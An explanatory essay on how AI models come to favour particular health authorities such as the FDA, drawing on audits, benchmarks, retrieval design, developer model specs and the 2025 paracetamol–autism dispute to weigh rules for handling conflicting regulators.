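> Heavy daily kratom use often leads to dependence. In a survey of 293 regular users in Malaysia, more than half scored as severely dependent, though many drank several glasses a day, so your risk may be lower if you take less. Kratom can also injure the liver. This seems to be rare, but nobody has counted cases well enough to give a percentage. If your skin or eyes turn yellow or your urine turns dark, you should stop taking it and see a doctor that day. The controlled studies lasted days or weeks, so the effects of many years of use are largely unknown. Kratom can also raise the levels of some medicines. Do you take any?

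This names two outcomes and gives a denominator for the one that has one.

An overconfident answer to the same question might be:

> Yes, natural kratom leaf is safe for long-term use. The FDA's own study gave people up to 12 grams and found no serious side effects.

The second sentence is true, but it doesn't support the first. A corrected version would be:

> Nobody has shown that long-term kratom use is safe. The FDA's study found no serious side effects in 40 volunteers, but they took only single doses, so it can't show what daily use does. With so few people, it could also have missed a serious reaction that affects several in every hundred. Heavy daily users often become dependent, and a few people have had liver injuries, usually within weeks of starting. A study that followed several thousand daily users and similar non-users for years could show how common these harms are.

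The corrected answer still mentions the FDA study, because a user who has read about it elsewhere will want to know why it doesn't settle the question. The answer would need rewriting for someone who takes 7-OH tablets.

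## How assistants come to favour some authorities

An assistant can't give every health authority's view, so when a user asks about kratom without naming a country, it has to start with one authority's view. The default authority is the one whose position the assistant presents as the answer.

An assistant can come to treat one health authority as its default in four ways. The authority may appear more often than others in the text the model learned from, or more often in text written in the user's language. It may have published most of the documents the assistant can search. The developer may also have written rules that favour it or authorities of its kind.

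### The FDA in 35,055 answers

In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) measured which authorities models name without being asked. They wrote 19 short mental-health cases, including depression, binge-eating disorder and a recent bereavement, each in three versions narrated by a clinician, a relative and the patient. They paired every version with five questions, one asking openly what the model would recommend and the others asking about medicines, therapy, procedures and apps. They put the resulting 285 prompts to 41 models from eight developers, three times each. They then searched the 35,055 answers for regulators, guideline bodies and other sources on a list they had fixed before counting.

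The FDA appeared in 19.9 per cent of the answers, or roughly 7,000. The list covered medicines regulators from six jurisdictions, but national regulators other than the FDA appeared in fewer than 0.1 per cent of the answers, or at most 35. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) appeared in about 3 per cent, as did the acronym APA, which can stand for the American Psychiatric Association or the American Psychological Association.

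The FDA appeared in 45 per cent of models' answers about procedures and 30 per cent of those about medicines, but only 6 per cent of those about therapy. This makes sense because the FDA approves drugs and devices but doesn't regulate talking therapies. The answers about therapy rarely mentioned any regulator or guideline body. Instead, 47 per cent of them described a treatment as "evidence-based" and 26 per cent described one as the "gold standard". Readers can't check either description without knowing who judged the evidence.

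Assistants also named fewer authorities to patients and relatives than to clinicians. NICE and the APA each appeared in 7 per cent of answers to clinicians and in under 1 per cent of answers to everyone else.

All the prompts were written in American English, came from US accounts and named no country, so the FDA was a sensible guess at the relevant regulator. The researchers also tested the models without web search or the hidden instructions that consumer products add. The audit therefore can't show what ChatGPT would say to someone in Manchester. But the models it tested rarely mentioned a second regulator.

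### Naming a body and relying on it

In nine cases out of ten, the word after "FDA" was "approved" or "cleared". "FDA-approved" is a stock phrase in American writing about medicines, and a model can produce it after a drug's name just because the words often appear together. Counting mentions of the FDA therefore doesn't show how much the agency's view shaped the advice.

A model can also follow an authority without naming it. Lisdexamfetamine is the only medicine the FDA has approved for binge-eating disorder, and all 41 models brought it up. When the question was about medicines, they recommended it in 91 per cent of answers to clinicians and 79 per cent of answers to patients. NICE's 2017 guideline, by contrast, starts with guided self-help and therapy, and says not to offer medication as the only treatment. The models' answers fit reliance on the FDA, but they would also fit reliance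 on the trials that persuaded the FDA. (When the question was open, the figures were 92 per cent for clinicians and 18 per cent for patients. Part of that gap may exist because the clinicians' version always named the diagnosis and the patients' version often didn't.)

Models often recognise official advice but cannot name its source. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, collected 3,418 guidelines from nine countries and regions and two international organisations. They extracted 32,155 recommendations and generated a conversation around each one. Eight models, released between April 2024 and August 2025, had to identify the recommendation in the conversation and give the title of the guideline it came from. In a separate test, the researchers cut the conversation off just before the advice and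 checked whether the model's reply followed the guideline.

The models spotted between 71 and 90 per cent of the recommendations but gave the right title for only 3.6 to 29.7 per cent. GPT-5 did best on titles, though its score was slightly lower, at 27.7 per cent, on recommendations where a mistake could quickly kill or disable someone. DeepSeek-R1 spotted the most recommendations, 89.6 per cent, and gave the right title for 13.2 per cent. No model got more than 60 per cent of titles right for any country, region or organisation.

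Asking for an exact title is a demanding test, because a model may correctly report that NICE issued some advice but be unable to give the document's title. Newer models may do better, and those that search can look the title up. Still, if an assistant names a guideline from memory, the user should check that it exists.

Agreement with a guideline is also weak evidence that an assistant relied on it. Tan and colleagues read 20 GPT-4o replies that agreed with guidelines published after the model's release. Some of the guidelines repeated older advice. The American flu-vaccine guideline for 2024–25, for example, kept the 2022–23 recommendation that nearly everyone aged six months or over be vaccinated every year. Other recommendations required little more than tact. An assistant that tells a kratom user with jaundice to see a doctor agrees with the FDA, but it would probably have given the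 same advice if the FDA had never mentioned kratom.

To measure reliance, researchers would have to change what an authority says and see whether the advice changes. For documents that an assistant retrieves, they could estimate

reliance = *P*(advice | the authority's page is included) − *P*(advice | the page is removed)

Suppose an assistant answers a kratom question 100 times with the FDA's warning among its documents, and advises against kratom in 80 of the answers. With the warning removed, it advises against kratom in 76. The warning changed the advice in about 4 answers out of 100, even if 70 of the answers given with the warning named the FDA. Researchers can't easily measure the effect of training text this way, because they would have to train a second model on text that leaves out the FDA.

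### What the training text contains

In training, a model learns which names usually follow which phrases. If "FDA" follows "a drug approved by the" four times as often as "EMA" does in the training text, and we ignore other continuations, the model will learn probabilities near 0.8 for "FDA" and 0.2 for "EMA". Before picking a word, the system can adjust these probabilities with a setting called temperature, *T*, by raising each one to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

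At *T* = 1 the probabilities don't change. At *T* = 0.5 the system squares both, giving 0.64 and 0.04, and the FDA's share becomes 0.64/0.68, or 94 per cent. A fourfold lead in the training text therefore becomes a sixteenfold lead in the answers. Mentioning Lyon or Lisbon in the question would shift the probabilities towards the EMA, but many users don't say where they are.

The guideline results fit this account. Most models were better at naming guidelines from the United Kingdom, the United States and the WHO than those from other places. Four of the eight couldn't name any guideline from the European Society of Neurogastroenterology and Motility, a small specialist body that people quote far less often than the WHO. However, most developers don't publish their training text, so outsiders can't count how often each body appears in it.

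A source can be prominent in the text without being right, and that source can be a company. In the audit by Flathers and colleagues, models asked about apps recommended the meditation apps Headspace and Calm for all 19 cases, including bereavement. The researchers couldn't tell whether this came from marketing, the apps' popularity or something in the models' later training. They expect companies to try harder to get their products into chatbots' answers. Kratom sellers have the same incentive, and they already publish a great deal about the leaf's supposed effects.

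General writing also covers one kind of fact about medicines better than another. In *LABEL* (2026), Rayeed, Stewart and Ma compared how often different texts name a drug's approved uses and its contraindications, the conditions in which a person must not take it. They selected three uses and three contraindications for each of 574 drugs in a medical database.

If a text names *a* of a drug's uses and misses *b*, and names *c* of its contraindications and misses *d*, the odds ratio is

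(*a* × *d*) / (*b* × *c*)

A text that names two of the three uses and one of the three contraindications has a ratio of (2 × 2)/(1 × 1), or 4. A ratio of 1 means equal coverage. The researchers compared each drug only with itself before pooling the results, so famous drugs with long articles did not distort the pooled figures.

| Text | Uses named | Contraindications named | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
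| Wikipedia | 20.3% | 9.8% | 2.43 |
| PubMed abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% | 2.77 |
| Whole FDA label (472 drugs) | 23.7% | 22.9% | 1.05 |
| Only the label's section on uses or on contraindications | 19.1% | 2.6% | 9.85 |

PubMed is a database of biomedical research, and an FDA label is the official prescribing document for a medicine. All the percentages are low partly because the database lists narrow subtypes of disease, while ordinary writing tends to name the broader condition. The contraindications figure in the last row is low because most safety facts are elsewhere in the label, such as under warnings.

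Models showed a similar gap. Rayeed and colleagues gave five versions of the open model Qwen2.5 multiple-choice questions with five options, so guessing would score 20 per cent. Accuracy on questions about uses rose from 31.5 per cent in the smallest version to 49.8 per cent in the largest, but accuracy on contraindications stayed between 22 and 27 per cent at every size. The largest version had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the leading assistants would probably score higher. The link to training text is also only a correlation.

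If the gap carries over to larger models, a model may be more likely to learn that the FDA approved a drug than to learn whom the FDA warned against taking it. The FDA could then be the model's default authority on what medicines are for but have much less influence on its advice about who should avoid them.

### The language of the question

When a user asks a question in German, the assistant is more likely to answer in German, and German text contains more about German authorities, so the answer is more likely to favour them. This can help a user in Hamburg, but a user's language doesn't reliably indicate where they live. A Spanish speaker in Texas lives under American rules, and an English speaker could be in Ohio, Lagos or Bangkok.

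Schlicht, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked four models the same disease-related questions in English, German, Turkish and Chinese (*Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?*). They used GPT-4o to split each answer into parts and compare each part with the English version. The short direct answers were fairly stable, with inconsistencies in 15 to 38 per cent of cases depending on the model and language, but the parts about guidelines and evidence were inconsistent in 38 to 78 per cent.

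The second range includes differences much milder than citing rival authorities in different languages. An answer counted as inconsistent if it only partly agreed with the English one or lacked the relevant part, and Turkish answers often left out guidelines and evidence. English answers tended to include more references to studies and research organisations. GPT-4o's verdicts also matched those of human readers only moderately well for German. The results suggest that people who ask in a language other than English often get different, and sometimes less, support for the same basic answer. The study used models from 2024, and the two from OpenAI were more consistent than the two open ones.

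In *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?* (2025), Garg and Fetzer tested whether models agree with European regulators in different languages. They took 1,975 nutrition and health claims authorised in the British or EU registers, translated them into 21 languages, and asked seven models whether the evidence supported each claim. Accuracy was about 97 per cent in English and 98 in Portuguese, but 92 in Korean and 89 in Persian.

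Every claim on this list was authorised, so a model that always answered "supported" would have scored 100 per cent. The scores measure how often a model accepted claims that British or EU regulators had authorised, but not whether it would have caught a false one. GPT-4o-mini, one of the models under test, produced the translations, although translating them back into English gave text close in meaning to the original. The result is still striking, because the models disagreed with the regulators about four times as often in Persian as in English, even though the regulators' decision was the same in every language.

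Garg and Fetzer also tested models on 9,088 claims that journalists had checked, mostly about the United States. The models got between 28 and 44 per cent of these wrong. They did best on claims from the CDC and Fox News websites, and worst on abstracts from *Nature*. The equally good results for Fox News make it unlikely that the models were deferring to the CDC. Garg and Fetzer suggest that style explains the difference, since "The CDC says..." introduces one short claim, while a scientific abstract combines several hedged findings. A better test of deference would attach different authorities' names to the same sentence.

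A developer's location may matter as well as the language. GPT-5 did better than DeepSeek-R1 and both Qwen models at naming guideline titles from most places, but not from mainland China. Tan and colleagues suggest that the Chinese developers trained their models on more Chinese guidelines. Users in Shanghai and Chicago might therefore get different default authorities partly because they use different companies' products.

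### The documents an assistant can search

Retrieval can override what a model learned in training, but only with documents the retrieval system can reach. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced configurations of its models for healthcare that search a dedicated medical index, a collection prepared for fast searching. The system turns the user's question into a search, scores the indexed passages for relevance and gives the model the few that score highest.

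The people who build an index decide which publishers go into it, how the software ranks passages and how many passages the model receives. Suppose an index contains 40 FDA pages about kratom and one from Thailand's health ministry, all equally relevant, and the model receives five. The Thai page has a 5/41 chance, or about 12 per cent, of being among them, so most answers will leave it out even though nobody excluded it. If the builders had never added the Thai page, the chance would be zero however the user phrased the question.

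Other medical search tools choose their sources in different ways. OpenEvidence, an American product for clinicians, signed agreements in 2025 to use material from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *JAMA* journals. UpToDate, a reference work that many hospitals buy, offers an AI tool that draws on articles by its own clinical authors and editors. The DEA's Ask REGIS uses only documents the DEA has approved. An assistant that searches the open web leaves most of the selection to a search engine.

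Medical journals would be a good source on how kratom affects the liver, but they would be almost useless for finding out whether Kansas has banned it, and the DEA's documents could be misleading on that question. The label "Answers from trusted medical sources" is therefore less informative to users than a list of the publishers, their countries and the date of the last update.

Rayeed and colleagues show how much accuracy depends on whether the collection contains the relevant fact. When a retrieved passage named the right condition, three mid-sized models gained 14.2 percentage points on contraindications and 11.1 on uses. So the models could use safety information when they had it. When the passage didn't mention the condition, accuracy fell, mainly because the models more often replied that they lacked the information, which is the right response when a search finds nothing relevant.

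When given passages about a broader group of diseases, the models were less likely to answer "I don't know" and often picked a closely related disease instead. An assistant could make a similar mistake with kratom by applying a page about "kratom products" to the leaf when the page is entirely about 7-OH tablets.

Targeting a search more closely doesn't help much if the collection contains little relevant material. When Rayeed and colleagues devoted half of their PubMed search to side effects and contraindications, the share of contraindications found rose only from 10.2 to 11.4 per cent. They recommend sending safety questions to official FDA labels. Using the labels raised accuracy from 40.0 to 55.8 per cent on the 135 contraindication questions that the label could answer, but lowered it by 4.9 points on the other 211. The overall gain was about 3 points. A system should therefore check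 that the label covers the condition before relying on it.

The recommendation would also deliberately make the FDA the default authority on drug safety. That may be a worthwhile trade-off for approved medicines, because their labels list harms as fully as benefits. But kratom leaf is not an approved medicine, so it has no such label. A system that relied on labels would find nothing about kratom and might fall back on general writing, where warnings are harder to find.

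### What developers' rules ask for

Developers could counteract this by telling models which bodies to trust, but their published principles mostly cover how to treat viewpoints in general. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announced a version of the Model Spec based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

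Honesty is the value in OpenAI's Model Spec most relevant to conflicting authorities. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of. The Spec also sets a strong default of approaching questions objectively. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear.

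Suppose a user writes, "I love kratom and I'm sick of the scaremongering. Is it safe?" Under this default, the assistant shouldn't lead with the WHO committee's decision not to review kratom just because the user would like to hear it. If the user asked for the strongest case against the FDA's position, the assistant could write it.

The new Spec says more than the old one about context, such as earlier conversations and stored memories. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the guidance as saying that the model should adjust to information about the user without overgeneralising or overriding the details of a request. An assistant with a stored memory that a user lives in Kuala Lumpur could therefore start with Malaysia's position without being asked, which would be the wrong one if the user has since moved to Bangkok.

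Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can also add hidden instructions, within limits that OpenAI sets. A British clinic could tell its chatbot to answer from NICE guidance, and a kratom shop might tell its own to present kratom favourably. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI commits never to use such instructions in ChatGPT itself to intentionally compromise objectivity. This promise is valuable, but it wouldn't cover an accidental bias towards the FDA that comes from the training text.

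Earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec already made objectivity the default. In February 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models should avoid steering users with an agenda. McKay explains in *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* that this ruled out steering by selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints. Mowshowitz compared the new Spec with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

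In an example from the October 2025 version, a user asks for a paragraph arguing that conversion therapy for gay and transgender people is harmful. The approved answer from OpenAI (2025) appeals to authority, beginning "Major medical bodies have found...", but doesn't name any of them. That is tolerable in a short persuasive paragraph on a matter where the leading medical associations broadly agree. If an assistant used the same words about kratom, the user couldn't tell which bodies it meant or that official bodies have reached different conclusions.

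Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, covers official bodies more directly. Under it, Claude should base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even where that conflicts with the position of a scientific or government body. Claude should also give balanced information on truly contested questions, but avoid false balance where the evidence is clear. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's approach as rules of action and Anthropic's as an emphasis on character and virtue.

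A model may not follow its developer's rules. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Auditing a model's actual answers is still the only way to find out which authorities it favours.

### What objectivity leaves undecided

Suppose a user who hasn't named a country asks whether daily kratom tea is acceptable. One assistant replies that the FDA warns against it. A second also mentions the FDA's warning, but adds that Thailand allows adults to buy the leaf and that a WHO committee thought serious toxicity was probably rare. A third hardly mentions any authority and describes what researchers know about dependence and liver injury. All three could be accurate, free of any agenda and honest about uncertainty, but the user might well stop drinking the tea after the first answer and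 keep drinking it after the second.

A ban on omitting viewpoints doesn't settle which answer is best. Even the second assistant leaves out almost all of the world's nearly 200 countries, and the three positions it gives the user answer different questions.

Anthropic's preference for evidence over official positions supports the third answer, which is the right approach when an agency has misread the studies. But that approach can't settle a disagreement that comes from different decision thresholds, as some of the disagreement in the UN vote on cannabis probably did. An assistant that then says "so it's fine" or "so you shouldn't" has applied its own threshold, or that of whichever authority was most common in its training text.

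Mowshowitz mainly criticises the new Spec because many of its examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A useful example here would be a user who hasn't said where they live asking about a substance that one competent regulator permits and another forbids on much the same evidence.

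## Which authority should count when official bodies conflict

When an assistant knows that two competent regulators disagree, it has to choose what to tell the user first. It could follow the user's national authority, the WHO, or most professional and scientific bodies. It could also assess the evidence on its own, or report the range of official positions with the reasons for each.

Paracetamol (called acetaminophen in the US and often sold there as Tylenol) is a better test of these five rules than kratom, because nobody knows enough about kratom to say which rule gives the right answer. Up to 65 per cent of pregnant women take paracetamol, according to surveys cited in the *Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine Statement* (2026), the guidance of the American society for specialists in high-risk pregnancy. Researchers have followed more than five million children to see whether it harms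 them. In September 2025 the US government broke with most other health authorities over whether it might cause autism.

### What officials said about paracetamol

On 22 September 2025 President Trump announced that the FDA would tell doctors that paracetamol in pregnancy "can be associated with a very increased risk of autism". He also told pregnant women to "fight like hell" not to take the drug. *Paracetamol (acetaminophen) use during pregnancy and autism risk*, a reply from the international federation of obstetricians (FIGO), quotes and objects to the statement about autism.

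The FDA was much more cautious in its own release that day. It had begun to change the drug's label and had written to doctors, but it said that "a causal relationship has not been established" and that some studies contradicted the association. It added that no other over-the-counter drug was approved to treat fever in pregnancy. In its letter, the FDA urged doctors to minimise the use of paracetamol for routine low-grade fevers, according to Axios' *Tylenol maker fights safety label change* (2025).

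Other authorities replied within two days. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) said in *Use of paracetamol during pregnancy unchanged in the EU* that it had found no evidence that the drug causes autism in children. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) said the same in *Paracetamol and pregnancy*, and warned women not to switch to ibuprofen, which can harm the foetus. The WHO (2025) said that extensive research had established "no consistent association". American obstetricians' societies kept recommending the drug.

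The FDA's written position on the facts was closer to the EMA's than the headlines suggested, since neither agency said that paracetamol causes autism. They differed mainly over how much a doubtful association should change what women do. The large factual disagreement was between the president and both agencies.

### What the studies found

Concern about acetaminophen predates the political dispute over it. In 2021 a group of scientists and doctors urged the FDA to review its guidance. According to *Acetaminophen's Role in Autism and ADHD*, 26 of the 29 observational studies the group reviewed had found an association with developmental disorders. SMFM puts the average relative risk in pooled analyses at 1.1 to 1.2 for autism and 1.2 to 1.3 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). If 13 in 1,000 unexposed children receive an autism diagnosis, that would mean 14 to 16 in 1,000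 exposed children.

Women take paracetamol for fever, infection and pain, conditions that may themselves affect the foetus. The meta-analysis *Prenatal exposure to paracetamol and risk of autism spectrum disorder* describes a study in which mothers with a higher genetic risk of ADHD were more likely to take the drug late in pregnancy, with the odds rising by 11 per cent for each standard deviation of genetic risk. These mothers would be more likely to have children with ADHD even if the drug had no effect.

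To deal with this, researchers compare siblings whose mother took paracetamol in one pregnancy but not the other. The largest such study covered 2.48 million Swedish children. The review *Paracetamol in pregnancy: Navigating clinical uncertainty* reports that 1.42 per cent of exposed children in the study had an autism diagnosis, against 1.33 per cent of unexposed children, but that the difference disappeared when siblings were compared. The hazard ratio between siblings, which compares how quickly diagnoses accumulate in the two groups, was about 0.99, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.93 to 1.05.

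Critics of the Swedish study point out that only about 7.5 per cent of its mothers had a record of taking paracetamol, when other studies find about half, as *Paracetamol in Pregnancy: Uncertain Evidence, Certain Consequences* explains. Many "unexposed" children must therefore have been exposed. If *u* is the share of supposed non-users who took the drug and *R* is its true relative risk, researchers will observe

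*R* / (1 − *u* + *uR*)

If half of all mothers took paracetamol, *u* is 42.5/92.5, or 46 per cent, and a true relative risk of 1.2 would look like 1.10. The sibling result would rule that out. But a woman who takes paracetamol for migraine in one pregnancy probably takes it in the next, so *u* could be higher among the siblings. If it were 80 per cent, a true relative risk of 1.2 would look like 1.03, which is inside the confidence interval. So the study is strong evidence against a large effect and weaker evidence against a small one.

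A study of 2 million births in Taiwan exposed another weakness of the method. It found no overall association among siblings, but epocrates' *Maternal acetaminophen study finds no consistent link to child neurodevelopment* (2026) reports an autism hazard ratio of 1.75 when only the older child was exposed and 0.74 when only the younger one was. Paracetamol can't plausibly cause autism in older siblings and prevent it in younger ones, so something related to birth order must be distorting the comparison. If it raises one ratio and lowers the other by the same factor, we can cancel it out by taking the square root of their product, which is 1.14. For ADHD, with ratios of 1.33 and 0.75, the result is 1.00. But the distortion may not be symmetrical, and Scimex's *Is there a link between paracetamol during pregnancy and autism and ADHD* reports that the researchers called their results inconclusive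 at best.

In June 2026 a Hong Kong study of 708,020 mother-child pairs also found no association among siblings (Gotkine and Sohrabi, 2026, *Study Reveals No Link Between Prenatal Acetaminophen and Autism or ADHD*). The study counted only prescriptions, so it may have missed paracetamol that women bought themselves. A nationwide Danish study found no association either (CIDRAP, *Tylenol during pregnancy doesn't increase risk of child's autism or ADHD*).

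The most worrying results come from studies of umbilical cord blood. In one study, children with more paracetamol in their cord blood had 2.25 to 2.86 times the odds of an ADHD diagnosis. But the body clears half a dose in two or three hours, and hospitals often give paracetamol during labour. SMFM points out that a single sample can only reflect the last day or two of a pregnancy.

*The stronger the evidence, the weaker the link* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review published that October in which the associations shrank when researchers kept only the best studies, though some analyses still found small associations. The fairest summary is that paracetamol probably doesn't cause autism, and that if it does, the effect is small. That is slightly less reassuring than the MHRA's "no evidence". But a woman who has read about the cord-blood study will know that some evidence exists, and may stop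 trusting an assistant that denies it.

### What each rule would tell a woman with a fever

Suppose a pregnant woman in Ohio has a fever and asks an assistant whether she can take Tylenol.

| Rule | What she would hear |
| --- | --- |
| Follow the national authority | It may be linked to autism, so avoid it for a mild fever |
| Follow the WHO | Research has established no consistent link; ask your doctor |
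| Follow professional and scientific bodies | Take the lowest effective dose, because untreated fever can harm the baby |
| Judge the evidence | It probably doesn't cause autism, though a small effect is possible |
| Report the range of positions | The FDA warns of a possible link, and most other bodies haven't changed their advice |

A national authority knows which products local shops sell, local doctors usually work from its advice, and it answers to a government that voters can often remove. Following the MHRA would have worked well for a woman in Leeds. For a woman in Ohio, the assistant would first have had to decide whether "the national authority" meant the president or the FDA. If it chose the FDA, it could have told her that using the drug "remains reasonable" in "certain scenarios", but the FDA didn't say in its release which scenarios it meant.

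Vaccines are a more serious problem for this rule. In November 2025 the CDC changed its website to suggest that vaccines may cause autism. *Yet Another Study Finds No Causal Link Between Tylenol & Autism* (Geigner, 2026) criticises the change. The WHO says that large, high-quality studies from many countries have all found that vaccines don't cause autism. An assistant that always deferred to American agencies would have given parents worse information that month, although the science hadn't changed.

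Following the WHO avoids such swings and gives people in every country the same answer. It would be especially useful where the national regulator is weak or censored. But the WHO doesn't approve medicines, and its advice is often general. In its paracetamol statement, it advises caution with any medicine in the first three months of pregnancy but doesn't mention that this is also when a fever is most dangerous to the foetus. The WHO can also be confidently wrong, as it was in March 2020 when it told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne.

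Professional societies gave the most useful answer here, because their members have to treat the fever as well as consider the drug's risks. The Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine warns that cold remedies often contain paracetamol, so a woman who takes both may exceed the daily limit. But commercial interests can also shape a consensus among doctors. In the 1990s the American Pain Society, which took money from opioid makers, promoted pain as "the fifth vital sign", and doctors then prescribed far too many opioids. An assistant also has to decide which societies count. The American Academy of Pediatrics represents tens of thousands of doctors, while the American College of Pediatricians is a small conservative advocacy group with a similar name.

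An assistant that judges the evidence itself can notice that an agency has ignored the sibling studies, and it can consider a study published last week. It can also misread that study and still sound convincing. Nobody has shown that assistants are well calibrated on questions that experts haven't settled. An assistant's judgement also isn't fully independent of the agencies, because it learned from text that repeats their conclusions.

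Reporting the range of positions is the most transparent option and shows users that the matter is contested. On paracetamol, though, listing the positions without the reasons behind them would create false balance, with one warning set against one reassurance. A user who learns that the FDA itself said causation was unproven will understand the dispute much better than one who learns only that the FDA and the EMA disagree.

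### Goldman's tests for choosing between experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how someone with no training can decide which of two rival experts to believe. He suggested five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, what qualified people think of the experts (including their credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. An assistant can use some of these much better than a layperson.

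An assistant's biggest advantage is in evaluating arguments. Most people can't tell whether a sibling comparison is sound, so they judge experts by who sounds more confident or has an answer to every objection. Goldman saw some value in this, but a skilled debater can win while being wrong. An assistant can read the studies and check whether each side has answered the other. For example, the FDA mentioned "contrary studies" without describing them. The MHRA listed specific faults in the review that the US government had relied on, such as mothers having to remember years later what they took, but it didn't discuss how many users the Swedish records might have missed.

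An assistant can also quickly count how many agencies take each position, but Goldman warned against simply siding with the majority, because an agency that always copies another adds no evidence by agreeing with it. David Coady replied in *When experts disagree* that this principle doesn't always hold. One reason to doubt it is that an agency may have chosen carefully which other agency to follow, and that choice is some evidence that the other agency is reliable.

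This matters for paracetamol because the reassuring regulators are not all independent of each other. RegASK's *Global Regulators Confirm No Link Between Paracetamol Use in Pregnancy and Autism*, from a company that tracks regulations, says that every regulator it lists except Chile's found that the evidence didn't support causation. But the list includes national agencies in the EU that share the EMA's assessments. Austria's notice, BASG's *Use of paracetamol during pregnancy remains unchanged in the EU*, uses the EMA's headline and links to its statement. An assistant should give most of these national agencies less weight than an independent opinion.

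Credentials help much less, because everyone in this dispute has them and a user can look them up almost as quickly as an assistant can.

An assistant can search for conflicts of interest more easily than a person can, and in this case it would find them on every side. Kenvue, which makes Tylenol, opposed the new warning and would lose sales from it. A scientist behind the study the administration cited had received $150,000 from people suing the manufacturer, according to a Scripps News headline. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had promised in April to find the cause of autism by September. Even the European regulators had earlier advice to defend. But an assistant can find only what people have disclosed, and finding conflicts on every side doesn't show who is right.

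Checking track records would be the most useful of Goldman's tests, and an assistant could in principle do it best, by going through decades of an agency's warnings to see which ones later studies confirmed. Nobody seems to have compiled such a record, and even a good one might not show how reliable the agency is now. The FDA earned much of its reputation by keeping thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, off the American market in the early 1960s. That success reflects the procedures and staff of the time, and a new administration can replace both.

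Some philosophers doubt that tests like Goldman's help much. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes assessing the issue from assessing the people who testify about it. It accepts that the first approach is extremely unpromising for a novice, but doubts that the second reliably leads to better-justified beliefs. An assistant can combine the two because it knows more than a novice, though it still needs to consider what the people who ran the trials or saw the unpublished data say.

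### Whether disagreement should lower confidence

Philosophers call people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagined two friends who work out their equal shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. He argued that both should become much less confident, because neither has any reason apart from the disputed sum to think the other made the mistake. Adam Elga argued in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) that people should give a peer's view the same weight as their own.

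For health authorities, this would mean averaging their estimates. Neither the FDA nor the EMA published a figure, but suppose the FDA thought there was a 30 per cent chance that paracetamol causes some autism, and the EMA thought 5 per cent. An assistant that considered them equally reliable would put the chance at about 17.5 per cent. This need not change the advice. If a harmful effect would mean 2 extra cases per 1,000 children, the expected increase would be 0.35 per 1,000, which a pregnant woman would have to weigh against the known dangers of a high fever.

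In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005) and later work, Thomas Kelly objected that averaging leaves out the evidence itself. If one peer has read the evidence correctly and the other hasn't, the first has less reason to change their view. Politics makes this objection much stronger. If a government replaced the FDA's leaders and the new leaders announced a probability of 90 per cent, the average would rise to 47.5 per cent without any new studies.

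Christensen replies that people can stop treating someone as a peer if they have a reason that doesn't depend on the disputed question, such as a friend having drunk too much wine to add correctly. Kennedy's deadline is such a reason, because it gave the government a motive to announce something by September whatever the studies showed. The assistant must apply the same standard to agencies it agrees with, and it can't give the FDA less weight merely for reaching a different conclusion.

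Kelly's view seems right for studies an assistant can read, and Elga's and Christensen's views seem right for everything else. When an agency has seen confidential trial data, its opinion is evidence the assistant can't get any other way, and an unexplained disagreement between two such agencies should lower the assistant's confidence. When both agencies are interpreting the same published cohort studies, the assistant should give more weight to the studies than to the agencies' opinions.

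### Whether the answer should differ between countries

Following the national authority means giving different people different answers to the same question. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero et al., 2026) reports a survey of 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States on whether that is acceptable. The sample consisted of 170 medical professionals, 121 language technology researchers and 57 anthropologists. They had to choose between two positions: that the language of a question shouldn't affect a medical answer, or that answers should reflect the medical approaches of the culture that uses the language.

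At least three-quarters of the anthropologists in each country chose adaptation. Among the medical professionals, 57 per cent chose it in the United States, 47 per cent in Spain and 35 per cent in Germany. Only the difference between the United States and Germany was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that American clinicians may be more aware of cultural differences in medicine.

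Bui and colleagues then told 11 open-weight models to answer as members of these professions from each country. When playing medical professionals, the models chose consistency 84 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for real ones. They also didn't reproduce the difference between countries. English prompts pushed the models further towards consistency and German prompts pushed them away from it, the opposite of the pattern among real people. So a developer can't learn what doctors want by asking a model to impersonate them.

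The survey is only indirect evidence about health authorities, because it asked about language and culture. Its two options also combined questions that deserve separate answers. The name on the packet, the recommended screening schedule and the nearest source of care depend on the country, but whether paracetamol affects a foetus does not. Treating every local difference as an error also causes problems. Bui and colleagues describe an Indian health chatbot that lost marks on HealthBench because its advice on breastfeeding left out US federal law. Nobody has yet tested whether patients make better decisions with consistent or adapted answers.

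### Political and commercial pressure

Official statements can change behaviour quickly. CIDRAP cites papers in *The Lancet* and *Pediatrics* that found fewer pregnant women took paracetamol after the president's announcement. An assistant that repeated the announcement by default would have added to this effect, while one that contradicted the announcement might have reduced it.

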